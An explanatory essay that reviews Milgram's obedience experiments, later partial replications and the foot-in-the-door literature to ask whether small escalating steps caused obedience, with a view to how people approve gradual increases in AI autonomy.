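# Small steps and obedience: what Milgram's experiments and their partial replications show about approving more AI autonomy

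## What happened in Milgram's laboratory, switch by switch?

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran a series of experiments on obedience to authority at Yale University from August 1961 to May 1962. In each session an experimenter told a member of the public to give another person electric shocks, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. The shocks were fake, and the person who seemed to receive them was an actor. Milgram wrote in his book on the experiments, *Obedience to Authority* (1974), that he wanted to know how far people would follow such instructions before they refused. In the best-known versions, about two thirds went on to the last switch, which he counted as full obedience.

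Many people explain this result by graduated escalation, a sequence of requests in which each request is slightly larger than the last. They think the small steps led participants to do something they would have refused at the outset. The same reasoning now serves as a warning about AI autonomy, meaning how much an AI system may do without a person approving each action. People who would never give an AI system wide powers all at once might do so gradually. Whether Milgram's work supports that warning depends on how the steps affected participants in his laboratory.

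### The cover story and the machine

Milgram's first published version of the experiment appears in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). He used a newspaper advertisement and letters to recruit 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and the surrounding area for what he presented as a study of memory and learning. They included postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each received $4.50, and the experimenter told them the money was theirs for coming, whatever happened afterwards.

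On arrival the participant met a second man who appeared to be another volunteer. He was a 47-year-old accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part, and most observers found him mild and likable. The experimenter, a biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, explained that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning. One man would be the teacher and the other the learner, and they drew slips of paper from a hat to decide. Both slips were marked "Teacher", so the real participant always became the teacher. Milgram thought the draw helped produce obedience, because the teacher believed he had run the same risk of becoming the learner.

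The teacher then watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in an adjoining room and attach an electrode to his wrist. When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter said that they could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

The shock generator in the main room had a row of 30 switches. Each switch was labeled with its voltage, and each group of four also had a verbal label, from "Slight Shock" up to "Danger: Severe Shock". The last two switches had "XXX" in place of a verbal label. Pressing a switch lit a red lamp, set off a buzzer and moved the needle of a voltmeter. To make the machine convincing, the experimenter gave the teacher a sample shock of 45 volts from the third switch. Gibson (2019) points out in *The Obedience Experiments* that this was the only real shock in the procedure.

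The teacher read word pairs such as "blue box" and "nice day", then tested the learner by reading the first word of a pair with four possible partners. The learner answered by pressing one of four buttons, which lit up a number in the teacher's room. PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026) describes a five-step sequence for every shock. In Gibson's account, the teacher read the question, judged the answer (saying "wrong" if it was incorrect), announced the voltage, pressed the switch and read out the correct answer.

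The shocks grew stronger because of a rule that Milgram called the key command, which required the teacher to "move one level higher on the shock generator" after each error. The actor followed a fixed schedule of about three wrong answers to one right. Because the rule fixed the strength of each shock in advance, the teacher only had to decide whether to go on. He had to say each voltage aloud, so he could not easily lose track of where he was. He had also climbed part of the scale already, in a practice run of ten words that took him to 105 volts before the real test started again at 15.

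### What the teacher heard

In the first pilot sessions the learner made no protest, and Milgram recalled in *Obedience to Authority* that virtually everyone went to the end of the board, apparently indifferent to the labels. Because their scores were nearly all the same, he could not compare how obedient people were. He added mild protests, found them too weak, and replaced them with stronger ones.

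Two of the scripts are easy to confuse. In the version reported in the 1963 paper, which the book lists as Experiment 1 or the "Remote" condition, the teacher never hears the learner's voice. In Experiment 5, which Milgram used as the baseline for his later variations, the teacher hears a full script of cries and demands. The learner also mentions, while being strapped in, that a hospital detected a slight heart condition a few years earlier, and the experimenter brushes this aside.

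| Volts | Label on the machine | Experiment 1 (the 1963 paper) | Experiment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–60 | Slight Shock | No sound | No sound |
| 75–120 | Moderate Shock | No sound | Grunts from 75; at 120 he complains that it really hurts |
| 135–180 | Strong Shock | No sound | At 150 he demands to be let out and says his heart is bothering him; at 180 he cannot stand the pain |
| 195–240 | Very Strong Shock | No sound | At 195 he complains of his heart again; at 210 he says he will no longer take part |
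| 255–300 | Intense Shock | At 300 he pounds on the wall, then stops answering | Agonized screams from 270; at 300 he refuses to answer |
| 315–360 | Extreme Intensity Shock | He pounds again at 315, then falls silent | Screams at 315 and 330, with a last complaint about his heart, then silence |
| 375–420 | Danger: Severe Shock | Silence | Silence |
| 435–450 | XXX | Silence | Silence |

*Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) says the learner in Experiment 5 goes silent after the 345-volt switch, but in Milgram's own schedule his last cry comes at 330 volts.

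Each switch added the same number of volts, but some steps meant much more than others to the person taking them. In Experiment 1 a teacher could press 19 switches without hearing any sign of distress from the next room, and the learner kept answering the questions. Milgram acknowledged that a teacher might take this as the learner's willingness to "play the game". In Experiment 5 the learner responded to the tenth switch with an outright demand to stop, with 20 switches still to go. That demand may have been a breakpoint, a moment that differs in kind from those before it and so gives a person a reason to stop.

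Once the learner stopped answering, the experimenter told the teacher to wait five to ten seconds and then treat the silence as an error. Until then, about one question in four had brought no shock. After that, every question brought one, at a higher voltage each time. The lesson had also lost its point, since a learner who gave no answers was probably not learning the word pairs.

### The four prods

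If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with four scripted sentences, which Milgram called prods. They were "Please continue" or "Please go on"; "The experiment requires that you continue"; "It is absolutely essential that you continue"; and "You have no other choice, you must go on." He had to use them in this order, moving to the next only if the previous one failed, and to speak in a firm but polite voice. Each time the teacher balked, he started again from the first. Only a refusal after the fourth prod ended the session. The experimenter also had two replies for particular worries. One repeated the assurance about tissue damage, and the other told the teacher to go on whether the learner liked it or not.

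A teacher who never refused gave the 450-volt shock three times before the experimenter called a halt.

The experimenter had no means of punishing a teacher who refused his prods, and the teacher could keep the money either way. Some teachers noticed this. An industrial engineer whom Milgram called Jan Rensaleer stopped at 255 volts. When the experimenter told him he had no other choice, he answered indignantly that he did, because he had come of his own free will. Even so, he told the interviewer afterwards that he should have stopped at the learner's first complaint. He had wanted to, but he had turned to look at the experimenter and gone on.

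### What people expected and what happened

Before reporting his results, Milgram gave 14 psychology students at Yale a detailed description of the set-up and asked them how 100 Americans of varied ages and occupations would behave. On average, they predicted that 1.2% would reach 450 volts, and the highest prediction was 3%. Psychiatrists later predicted that most people would go no further than 150 volts, about 4% would reach 300, and about one in a thousand would reach 450. Milgram also asked 110 people what they themselves would do, and all of them expected to disobey at some point.

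In the 1963 study, 26 of the 40 men (65%) went to 450 volts. None of the other 14 stopped before 300. Milgram conceded that a written description might not have conveyed the situation well to the forecasters. But observers who knew the details and watched through one-way mirrors also underestimated obedience.

Few of the men who continued were at ease. Participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter, and one man's seizure became so violent that Milgram had to stop the session. He interpreted the tension as a sign of genuine conflict, though researchers still dispute how many participants believed the shocks were real.

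Milgram then varied the situation. The table gives the main conditions in the numbering of his book.

| Experiment | What was different | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pounding on the wall only | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| 2 | Spoken protests through the wall | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| 3 | Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| 4 | Teacher had to force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
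| 5 | Spoken protests and a heart complaint | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| 6 | As 5, with other actors | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| 7 | Experimenter gave his orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| 8 | Women as teachers | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| 9 | Learner agreed to take part only if he could stop on demand | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| 10 | Shabby office in Bridgeport, no visible tie to Yale | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| 13 | An apparent fellow participant proposed the increases | 4 of 20 (20%) |
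| 15 | Two experimenters disagreed at 150 volts | 0 of 20 |
| 17 | Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| 18 | Someone else pressed the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

Experiments 5 and 6 differed only in the actors, yet their obedience rates were 65% and 50%. With 40 people in each condition, a gap of that size can easily be due to chance. That is a reason not to make much of the lower rate in Bridgeport, and Milgram did not consider that difference significant.

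Other differences between conditions were larger. Obedience fell by almost two thirds when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Several teachers in that condition gave weaker shocks than he had ordered, and some told him they were raising the level, because they found lying easier than open refusal. When two experimenters contradicted each other, 18 of the 20 teachers stopped at that point, one had already stopped, and one went a single step further. The learner's words had much less effect. Obedience was about the same when he protested aloud or complained about his heart as when he pounded on the wall.

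The familiar figure of 65% therefore describes only some versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) used the records at Yale, which cover 23 conditions, including several that Milgram's book leaves out. It excluded two conditions in which going on to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. In the remaining 21 conditions, the last switch was reached by 323 of 740 participants, or 43.6%. This pooled rate does not measure how obedient people are in general, because Milgram designed his conditions to push the rate up or down, and a different selection would have given a different average.

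More informative is their analysis of what moved the rate. They coded every condition on 14 properties and used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each property shifts the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. The odds here are the number of people who reach 450 volts divided by the number who do not. Eight properties had a statistically reliable effect:

- When nobody explicitly ordered the teacher to raise the shock, the odds fell by a factor of about 16.
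- Fellow teachers who refused cut them by a factor of about 12.
- They were about nine times higher when another person pressed the switch.
- A learner who was a friend or relative of the teacher lowered them to roughly an eighth. Only 3 of 20 people reached 450 volts in that condition, which Milgram never published.
- Disagreement between experimenters had an effect of similar size.
- The odds also fell when the experimenter was absent, and as the learner came physically closer.
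- The eighth effect ran the wrong way. Obedience was somewhat higher when a peer stood in for the scientist, and Haslam and colleagues suspected that this came from overlap between their codes.

The teacher's sex, the learner's heart complaint and the move to Bridgeport made no reliable difference once the model included the other properties. Four of the eight effects (the rebellious peers, the disagreeing experimenters, the friend or relative and the indirect role) rest on one condition each, so for these the regression is still close to comparing one small group with the rest, even with the data pooled.

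### Milgram's explanation, and the factor he held constant

In his 1974 book, published after the experiments, Milgram proposed that a person who enters a system of authority passes into an agentic state, in which he sees himself as "an agent for carrying out another person's wishes" and no longer feels responsible for what he does. His moral concern shifts to how well he is serving the authority. One participant in Experiment 5 protested at 180 volts and asked who would take responsibility if anything happened to the learner. The experimenter said he would, and the man continued to 450 volts.

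In Milgram's theory, "binding factors" keep a person in the situation and "strain" pushes him to leave it. He disobeys when the strain is stronger than the binding factors. The learner's screams are a source of strain. The binding factors Gibson lists include the teacher's sense of obligation to the experimenter, his anxiety about disobeying, and the graded shock sequence itself. So Milgram counted the small steps as one of several things that made it hard to stop.

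Milgram's conditions cannot show how much the small steps contributed to obedience. In 18 of the 21 conditions that Haslam and colleagues pooled, somebody explicitly ordered the teacher to raise the shock, and the increase was always 15 volts. With so little variation, a regression cannot estimate the steps' effect. The other three conditions removed the order to escalate, so they do not isolate the effect of the steps either. In one of these, teachers chose the voltage themselves, and 1 of 40 used the top switch.

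With the same 30 steps, 37 of 40 people continued to 450 volts when somebody else pressed the switches, but 4 of 40 did when two fellow teachers had walked away. Small steps alone were therefore not enough to get most people to 450 volts. They may still have made each further shock easier to give. Testing this would require changing the steps while keeping the orders the same.

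## Did the small steps cause the obedience?

The psychologist S. J. Gilbert argued in 1981 that the small steps caused much of the obedience. On this hypothesis, the first shock, at 15 volts, is so mild that hardly anyone would refuse to give it, so the experimenter wins the teacher's cooperation before the danger is clear. Each later shock is only 15 volts stronger than the one before, so the teacher never reaches an obvious point to stop. He can't give a good reason for refusing one shock when he has just given another almost as strong.

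An experimenter could use small steps without a harmless start by beginning at 300 volts and rising by 15 at a time, or a harmless start without small steps by asking for 15 volts and then for 300. Milgram's 30 switches always combined the two, so his results cannot separate their effects.

The harmless start looks like the weaker half of the hypothesis, because the teacher could see the labels and knew the rule for raising the shock. But a teacher who knew where the scale ended might not have expected to get there, and might reasonably have assumed that the learner would improve or that the experimenter would stop the experiment.

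### Why one shock might make the next one easier

Milgram's small steps resemble what psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request are sometimes more likely to agree to a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported it in 1966. In one of their studies, callers asked housewives in California a few questions about household products. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards. The women who had answered the questions were more than twice as likely to agree as women who heard only the large request.

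Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, call Gilbert's version a "multiple foot-in-the-door", in which each shock is a small request that prepares the participant for the next. They extend the idea as far as Germans who began by painting a star on a Jewish shop window, later threw a stone through it, and ended by taking part in murder. In the same passage they concede that nobody has yet demonstrated this reading of Milgram's experiments empirically.

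The ordinary foot-in-the-door effect is also fairly modest. *To comply or not comply* (1975) describes an experiment in which some people first received a small request, some a large one and some none. All of them then heard a moderate request, to answer 30 questions for a different organization. Agreement was 51.9% after the small request, 33.3% after none and 21.9% after the large one. The small request was a single request for something harmless, and nobody stood over these people and told them to go on. Milgram's teachers received up to 30 requests within one session, all from the same man. The effect might accumulate over so many requests, or it might fade after the first few, and we can't tell which from an experiment with two requests.

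Not all explanations of the effect make the size of the steps important. Milgram's own explanation, in his 1974 book, is that a teacher who has given a series of shocks has to justify them to himself, and one way to do so is to carry on. If he breaks off, he admits that what he has done so far was wrong. Every further shock adds to what he would have to admit, so stopping should become harder the longer he continues. On this account, though, 20 shocks of equal strength would also make it harder for him to stop. He keeps going because of the number of shocks he has already given, and the small steps matter mainly because they let him give so many before he objects.

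*Alive and well after all these years* (Burger, 2011) draws on two later ideas, people's need to be consistent and self-perception, the theory that people learn what they are like partly by watching what they do. A teacher who has pressed ten switches may come to see himself as someone who does what the experimenter asks, and so press the eleventh. An earlier review, *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999), lists six processes that a small first request can set in motion: self-perception, reactance (the urge to resist pressure), conformity, consistency, attributions and commitment. With that many processes at work, it is hard to predict from theory alone how a series of 30 requests will turn out.

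The small steps are only one of four features that, in Burger's view, made it hard for teachers to do anything but continue. The second is that responsibility was unclear, since a teacher could assign it to the experimenter, the scientist who designed the study or the university. The third is that the situation was new to the teachers, so they looked to the one person in the room who seemed to know what was normal. The fourth is that they had little time to think, because they had to work "at a brisk pace" and the experimenter prodded them whenever they delayed. Burger guesses that significantly fewer teachers would have continued if given a few minutes to think after the learner's first protests.

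His second guess is that few people, if any, would have pressed the 450-volt switch if Milgram had asked them to start there. The claim that the steps caused the obedience most often rests on this guess. It is plausible, but even if true, it would not isolate the effect of the steps. A teacher who reaches 450 volts by the usual route has already given 435, and in most conditions the experimenter has sat there unalarmed throughout. That teacher has some evidence, however poor, that the next shock will not be a disaster, while one who starts at 450 has none. Part of the difference between them would come from this evidence, and only part from the steps wearing down resistance.

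### Two teachers with different rules

An invented example makes Gilbert's hypothesis precise enough to test. Adams and Baker both dislike hurting people, but they use different rules to decide when to stop. Adams refuses any shock above 200 volts. Baker compares each requested shock with the last one he gave, or with zero if he has given none, and refuses only if it is more than 30 volts higher.

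| What the experimenter asks for | Adams: nothing above 200 volts | Baker: no jump of more than 30 volts |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 30, 45 and so on to 450 | Stops after 195 | Goes to 450 |
| 30, 60, 90 and so on to 450 | Stops after 180 | Goes to 450 |
| 45, 90, 135 and so on to 450 | Stops after 180 | Refuses the first shock |
| 150 at once | Agrees | Refuses |
| 450 at once | Refuses | Refuses |

On Milgram's machine, Adams presses 13 switches and refuses the fourteenth, at 210 volts. Baker never stops, because each request is only 15 volts higher than the last. Yet Baker would refuse a first request for 150 volts, which Adams would accept. The size of the steps hardly affects Adams, but Baker goes to the end if they are 30 volts and never starts if they are 45.

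Another hypothetical teacher, Clark, does whatever the experimenter tells him. Milgram's experiment could not distinguish Clark from Baker, because both go to 450 volts. Gilbert's hypothesis is that many of Milgram's obedient teachers were like Baker, but if authority alone explains the obedience, they were like Clark. Milgram's figure of 65% is consistent with both explanations.

To find out, an experimenter has to compare people who take the small steps with people who skip them. Suppose one group climbs to 150 volts in the usual way and another group's first request is for 150. A person like Adams would give the same answer in both groups, whatever his limit is, and so would a person like Clark. Only people like Baker would answer differently, so if everyone followed one of these three rules, the refusal rate in the second group would be higher by the share of people like Baker. Most real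 people probably pay some attention to both the level and the jump, but the difference between the two groups is still the right thing to measure.

The steps on Milgram's scale are equal in volts, but each is a smaller percentage increase than the last. Going from 15 to 30 volts is an increase of 100%, from 150 to 165 an increase of 10%, and from 435 to 450 an increase of about 3%. A teacher who judged requests by proportion would therefore find the second switch the hardest to justify, though the shock was still trivial, and the last switch the easiest. Even a rule against more than doubling the previous shock would have allowed him to reach 450 volts.

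All of this leaves out the learner's protests. A teacher who ignored a rise of 15 volts could still notice a demand to be let out. Burger reports that Gilbert himself described the protest at 150 volts as a change in the kind of request, whereas the earlier changes had been only in degree.

### What happened when experimenters skipped the steps

Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb, psychologists at SWPS University in Wrocław, Poland, have run the direct tests of whether small steps cause obedience. Their first, *One Serious Shock Versus Gradated Series of Shocks* (2016), compares the two requests that separate Baker from Clark. One is to work up through the lower switches, and the other is to give a single severe shock, such as 150 volts, right away. For ethical reasons, they ended the series at the tenth switch, 150 volts, a limit they took from Burger's partial replication.

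The test did not establish Gilbert's effect. Grzyb and Doliński cited it in 2017 when they wrote that the hypothesis had still not been demonstrated empirically. They then tested the hypothesis in two more studies, reported in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020), apparently with no more success.

People in that laboratory nearly always comply, which affects how much these results count against Gilbert. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology described a replication in which 90% of 80 people pressed all ten switches. In the 2017 experiment, 35 of 40 people did so, and the experimenter had to say "Please continue" only about four times to those who finished. Teachers who knew that they would be the learner in the next round were no more likely to refuse, although the researchers had expected some of them to hold back. Two of 20 refused, compared with 3 of 20 in the ordinary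 version.

An experiment with so few refusals can miss a real difference between groups. In the replication with 80 people, refusals were three times as common when the learner was a woman, but the researchers told Mental Floss that the difference was far from statistically significant (*New Study Replicates Stanley Milgram's Infamous Shock Experiments*). In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 9 of the 40 people who had taught the learner before testing him refused, compared with 4 of the 40 who had only tested him. That difference was not significant either.

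An experiment with two groups of 40 can reliably detect only a large difference. If four people refused in the group that climbs to 150 volts, 12 would have to refuse in the group asked for 150 at once before a two-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gave a p-value below the usual 5% threshold. At least a fifth of the teachers would therefore have to behave like Baker in the example. Even if exactly a fifth did, an experiment of this size would miss the difference about half the time.

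Although compliance was nearly total, there was still room for the effect Gilbert's hypothesis predicts. He would expect more refusals from people who start at 150 volts, and refusals that begin near 10% can rise a long way. PsyPost's *People will follow harmful orders regardless of an authority figure's gender* reports a related concern about a later experiment, where the researchers suspected that very high compliance had hidden subtler influences.

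The Polish procedure can detect such a rise. In *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, Grzyb told the journalist Katarzyna Sankowska-Nazarewicz about a version in which teacher and learner first filled in a short questionnaire on controversial public issues. The experimenter then remarked that their answers agreed to an extraordinary degree, 98.4%. About half of these teachers withdrew. If the small steps had mattered as much as that remark, tests like these would probably have detected their effect.

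The more serious problem is that few people in this laboratory seem to want to stop. Stephen Gibson, whose book on the obedience experiments is mentioned above, raised this in the IBTimes UK article *Would you unwillingly deliver a painful electric shock to another person*. The Polish learner cries out in pain but never demands to be released, so the teacher feels too little pressure to stop. In Milgram's Experiment 5, the learner made that demand at 150 volts. Dolinski and Grzyb base their procedure on Experiment 2, which has no heart complaint, and in the 2025 version they removed the learner's final cry to be let out.

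Gilbert proposed that small steps carry people past a point where they would otherwise refuse. If nine people in ten will give a 150-volt shock without the steps, the steps can raise obedience only slightly. The tests may therefore show only that few people refuse an order to give a 150-volt shock when there is no demand for release. They also don't cover the higher voltages, where Gilbert's idea would matter most. There are 20 more switches above 150 volts, including all the ones with a danger label, and any pressure to justify earlier shocks would have had much longer to build up.

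A test of Gilbert's hypothesis could count prods as well as refusals, which might reveal more with the same number of people. In the 2025 experiment, the gap in refusals could have been due to chance, but the teachers who had taught the learner also needed more prods (a median of 0.5 against 0), and that difference was statistically significant. The experimenter has fewer occasions to prod someone who presses one switch than someone who presses ten, so a fair comparison would count only the prods at the 150-volt switch.

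The Polish tests are consistent with a narrower hypothesis than the popular one. They make it unlikely that a large share of people would refuse to start at 150 volts but would give that shock after nine smaller ones. They could easily have missed a modest effect at 150 volts, and nobody has tested for an effect at 300 or 450.

### Small steps without orders

The other way to test whether the steps caused the obedience is to keep them and remove the orders. Milgram came close to this in the condition where teachers chose the shock level themselves, and one in 40 (2.5%) used the last switch. Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* interprets the result as a sign that most people dislike inflicting painful shocks and are not sadistic.

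A teacher in this condition who had chosen 60 volts could have told himself that 75 was hardly different, and so on up the board, yet almost nobody escalated this way. That is strong evidence against the idea that finely graded options alone are enough to make people give stronger shocks. But Gilbert's hypothesis is about a sequence of requests, and nobody asked these teachers to increase the voltage.

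The condition in which an apparent fellow participant proposed the increases partly separates the effect of the steps from the effect of authority. The teacher faced a series of rising requests, but they came from someone with no more standing than himself. In this condition, 20% went to 450 volts, compared with 65% of those who took orders from the scientist and 2.5% of those who chose the shock levels themselves. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that a stepwise series of requests has some effect on its own and that authority adds a great deal more. The evidence for the effect of the steps is tentative, because the group had only 20 people and the fellow participant exerted social pressure as well as proposing steps.

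Grzyb and Dolinski's 2025 paper cites another comparison across Milgram's conditions. An average of 11.25% of teachers went to the end when they could stop without directly clashing with the experimenter, compared with 54.61% when stopping required such a clash. Grzyb and Dolinski connect this difference with Milgram's observation that teachers dreaded seeming arrogant or rude if they broke off face to face with the experimenter. Both sets of conditions used the same machine, so the small steps between its shock levels cannot account for the almost fivefold difference.

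The dread of a clash may also explain why small steps increase obedience, if they do. A teacher who must defend his refusal face to face needs a reason, and "this one is 15 volts more" is a poor one. He needs no reason if he can simply choose a lower switch. The lack of a breakpoint would then matter mostly when somebody is waiting for an explanation, and the steps and the authority would not be separate causes to be added together.

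### Orders without small steps

Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, has studied the opposite case, in which the orders keep coming but the harm does not grow. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) describes a method in which two volunteers take turns as "agent" and "victim", with no actor and no cover story about the shocks. Before the session, Caspar sets the shock at a level the victim calls painful but bearable, and it stays at that level. The agent sits alone, hears an order through headphones to give a shock or withhold it, and presses one of two buttons. A live video shows the agent the victim's hand twitching at each shock.

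Under orders, the agent hears "give a shock" 64 times and "don't give a shock" 32 times. Caspar chose this ratio assuming that people would become more willing to refuse the more often they had to hurt someone. The foot-in-the-door effect would make them less willing. The paper gives only totals for each person, not whether refusals rose or fell during the session.

In earlier, similar experiments, Caspar had tested about 800 people, and only 27 disobeyed, 21 of them to spare the other person. The 2021 study was designed to produce more disobedience, and 108 of its 180 volunteers said they had deliberately disobeyed at least some of the time. Even so, orders made a large difference. The volunteers who did the task both ways gave shocks on 68% of trials in the session with orders and on 32% when they were free to choose.

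So people will hurt someone repeatedly on instruction even when nothing escalates. Small steps are not necessary for this sort of obedience, and escalation cannot explain obedience in general. It is less clear how far this applies to Milgram's experiments, where people were told to do something far more objectionable, giving 450 volts to a man who had stopped answering. Caspar's shocks were mild, the victim had agreed to them, and the two volunteers changed places halfway through. Some of those who obeyed said that they had inflicted only what they would have accepted themselves. When people were free to choose, they still gave a shock about a third of the time, so many of them cannot have found it very objectionable.

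Caspar's design also repeats the shocks without increasing the harm. Milgram's own account, in which each act has to justify the ones before it, could apply to 64 equal shocks as well as to 30 rising ones. A series of equal shocks has no breakpoints. If Baker accepted the first shock, he would accept the rest, and so would Adams if the level was below his limit.

Volunteers in this study did refuse less often when they were given a reason for the task or would lose money by refusing. They refused 43.3% of the orders to give a shock when Caspar offered no purpose for the experiment, and 20.4% when she told them it was a control study of muscle activity. They refused 25.1% of the orders when they earned five cents for each shock, and 45.4% when they earned nothing. The shocks were equally strong throughout. These differences of about 20 percentage points are a useful comparison for the effect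 of the small steps, because that is about the smallest effect the Polish experiments could have been expected to detect.

Most other work in Milgram's tradition has combined escalating steps with orders to continue. Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers, at Utrecht University, replaced the shocks with verbal harassment. As Scientific American describes this kind of experiment, participants followed instructions to make negative comments to a job applicant until he failed a qualifying test and lost his chance of the job. The harassment escalated, as the shocks had. The Utrecht studies are good evidence that people also obey harmful instructions that don't involve electric shocks, and the harm they used is closer to what people do in offices. But because participants faced both the steps and the orders, these studies leave it as uncertain as Milgram's did which of the two caused the obedience.

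### The experiment that nobody has run

Setting the results side by side shows where the evidence is missing.

| | A person in authority asks | A person without authority asks |
|---|---|---|
| In small steps | 26 of 40 go to 450 volts in Milgram's Experiment 5 | 4 of 20 go to 450 volts when an apparent fellow participant proposes the increases |
| All at once | Dolinski and Grzyb tested this at around 150 volts and did not establish a difference from small steps | Apparently untested |

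The top row shows that authority matters when the steps stay the same. The left column should show what the steps add when the authority stays the same, but its two entries stop at different points on the scale. The right column would show whether the steps affect people who aren't being given orders, but half of it is empty.

A proper experiment would fill all four cells, using the same final act in each. About half of people would have to refuse that act when asked without any earlier steps, because if nearly everyone accepted or refused it, the steps would have little room to change the result. The experiment would also need an extra group that gives several equal, mild shocks before the large request, to show whether the gradual increase had weakened people's resistance or they had just got used to pressing the button. No ethics committee would allow 450 volts and a heart complaint, but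 an experimenter using Caspar's method could raise real shocks in steps to a level that the victim had agreed to beforehand.

Testing enough people is probably a bigger obstacle than the ethics. Suppose half of people refuse the final act when it comes at once, and small steps would cut that to 30%. An experiment would need about 93 people in each of its four groups, or roughly 370 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Showing that small steps work better with authority than without it would take several times as many. Grzyb's team took nearly a decade to put about 700 people through 15 versions of the procedure.

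The answer would determine which situations Milgram's experiments resemble. If small steps matter only when someone in authority is pressing for the next one, a person who approves gradual increases in AI autonomy without that pressure has less to fear than the slippery-slope argument suggests. If the steps work equally well without authority, that person is also at risk, and the rebelling peers and disagreeing experimenters who led so many of Milgram's teachers to stop would not help.

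## At which steps did people refuse?

Milgram recorded the last switch that each teacher pressed. Refusals clustered at the switches where the learner did something new, which suggests that the equal steps did not hide every stopping point.

Counting refusals is misleading because fewer people are left to refuse as the session goes on. A better measure is the refusal rate at each switch, which is the number of teachers who stop there divided by the number who reach it. A teacher who stops at 300 volts has given the 300-volt shock and refuses to give the next one.

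### Pounding on the wall

These rates are for the 40 men in Milgram's 1963 study, in which the learner made no sound until he pounded on the wall at 300 volts.

| Switch | Teachers who reached it | Teachers who stopped there | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 285 volts | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 300 volts | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 315 volts | 35 | 4 | 11.4% |
| 330 volts | 31 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 345 volts | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
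| 360 volts | 28 | 1 | 3.6% |
| 375 volts | 27 | 1 | 3.7% |
| 390 to 435 volts | 26 | 0 | 0% |

Of the 14 refusals, 11 came at 300, 315 and 330 volts. The step from 285 to 300 volts was no larger than the others, but at 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering.

The labels on the machine had much less effect. They changed four times before 300 volts, from "Slight Shock" up to "Intense Shock", and nobody stopped at any of these changes. Of the 28 men who gave 360 volts, one refused to go on to the first switch marked "Danger: Severe Shock", and none of the 26 still going stopped at "XXX". The label also changed between 300 and 315 volts, so it may have contributed to the five refusals there, but the remarks Milgram printed are mostly about the noise. One man said the learner was knocking and trying to communicate. Another said, "He's banging in there. I'm gonna chicken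 out."

The first of these men also complained that "these are terrific volts". He had been announcing the voltage all along, but it became a reason to stop only when he heard the knocking. The same noise at 30 volts might not have worried him. An event can matter more when the voltage is already high, even if the voltage alone stops nobody.

The pilot sessions point the same way, since almost nobody stopped when the learner made no protest.

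### The demand to be let out

In Experiment 5 the learner protested much earlier, and some teachers also stopped much earlier. Of the 40 teachers, 7 had stopped by 150 volts, when the learner demanded to be let out. Only 7 of the remaining 33 stopped over the next 20 switches, an average of little more than 1% per switch, although he screamed, complained again about his heart and finally fell silent. Because almost four in five of those who went past 150 volts reached 450, Burger later used 150 as the cut-off for his partial replication.

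Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, found the same pattern in eight of the experiments, with refusal most likely at 150 volts in each. Navarick (2012), in *Historical Psychology and the Milgram Paradigm*, identifies them as Experiments 2 to 6 and 8 to 10. The learner protested aloud in all eight, and exactly half of the 320 teachers overall went to 450 volts. Experiments with less obedience had more refusals at 150 volts, but refusals at other switches did not vary with obedience in this way. Navarick notes one possible exception, a slight rise at 300 volts, where the learner says he will give no more answers.

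Teachers who were still taking part did not become more likely to refuse as the learner's cries grew worse, which suggests that they were not responding mainly to his suffering.

Packer concluded that the teachers who refused put the learner's right to end the experiment above the experimenter's orders. Until he demanded to be released at 150 volts, the learner was a volunteer putting up with something unpleasant. After that, the teacher was shocking a man who had withdrawn his consent, and the later screams did not change that. This would make the demand a breakpoint in the full sense, and it agrees with Gilbert's view that the experimenter was making a different kind of request from that point on.

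At least one teacher, a professor of Old Testament, reasoned this way. He was in the same room as the learner and refused to continue after giving 150 volts. "If he doesn't want to continue, I'm taking orders from him," he told the experimenter. Milgram remarked that this was more a change in whose orders the professor took than an act of disobedience.

The cluster of refusals at 150 volts is well established, but Packer's explanation is less certain. The learner's demand to be released is also his first long outburst, after a few grunts and one complaint, so teachers may have responded to the surprise as much as to the withdrawal of consent. In Experiment 4, which had the lowest obedience of the eight, 150 volts was also the point at which the experimenter began telling teachers to force the learner's hand down. Some of the extra refusals there may have come from people who would press a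 switch but not hold a man's hand to a plate. With only eight experiments to compare, one unusual case can make a correlation much stronger.

Experiment 9 comes closest to directly testing whether consent matters. Before signing the release form, the learner said he would take part only if they let him out when he asked, and the experimenter grunted in a mildly positive way. When the learner did ask, at 150 volts, the experimenter told the teacher to go on regardless. Of the 40 teachers, 16 went to the end, compared with 20 of 40 in Experiment 6, which Milgram used as the control. Milgram thought the difference could easily be due to chance and called the social contract "a feeble determinant of behavior". If teachers had cared greatly about consent, the broken promise should have produced many more refusals.

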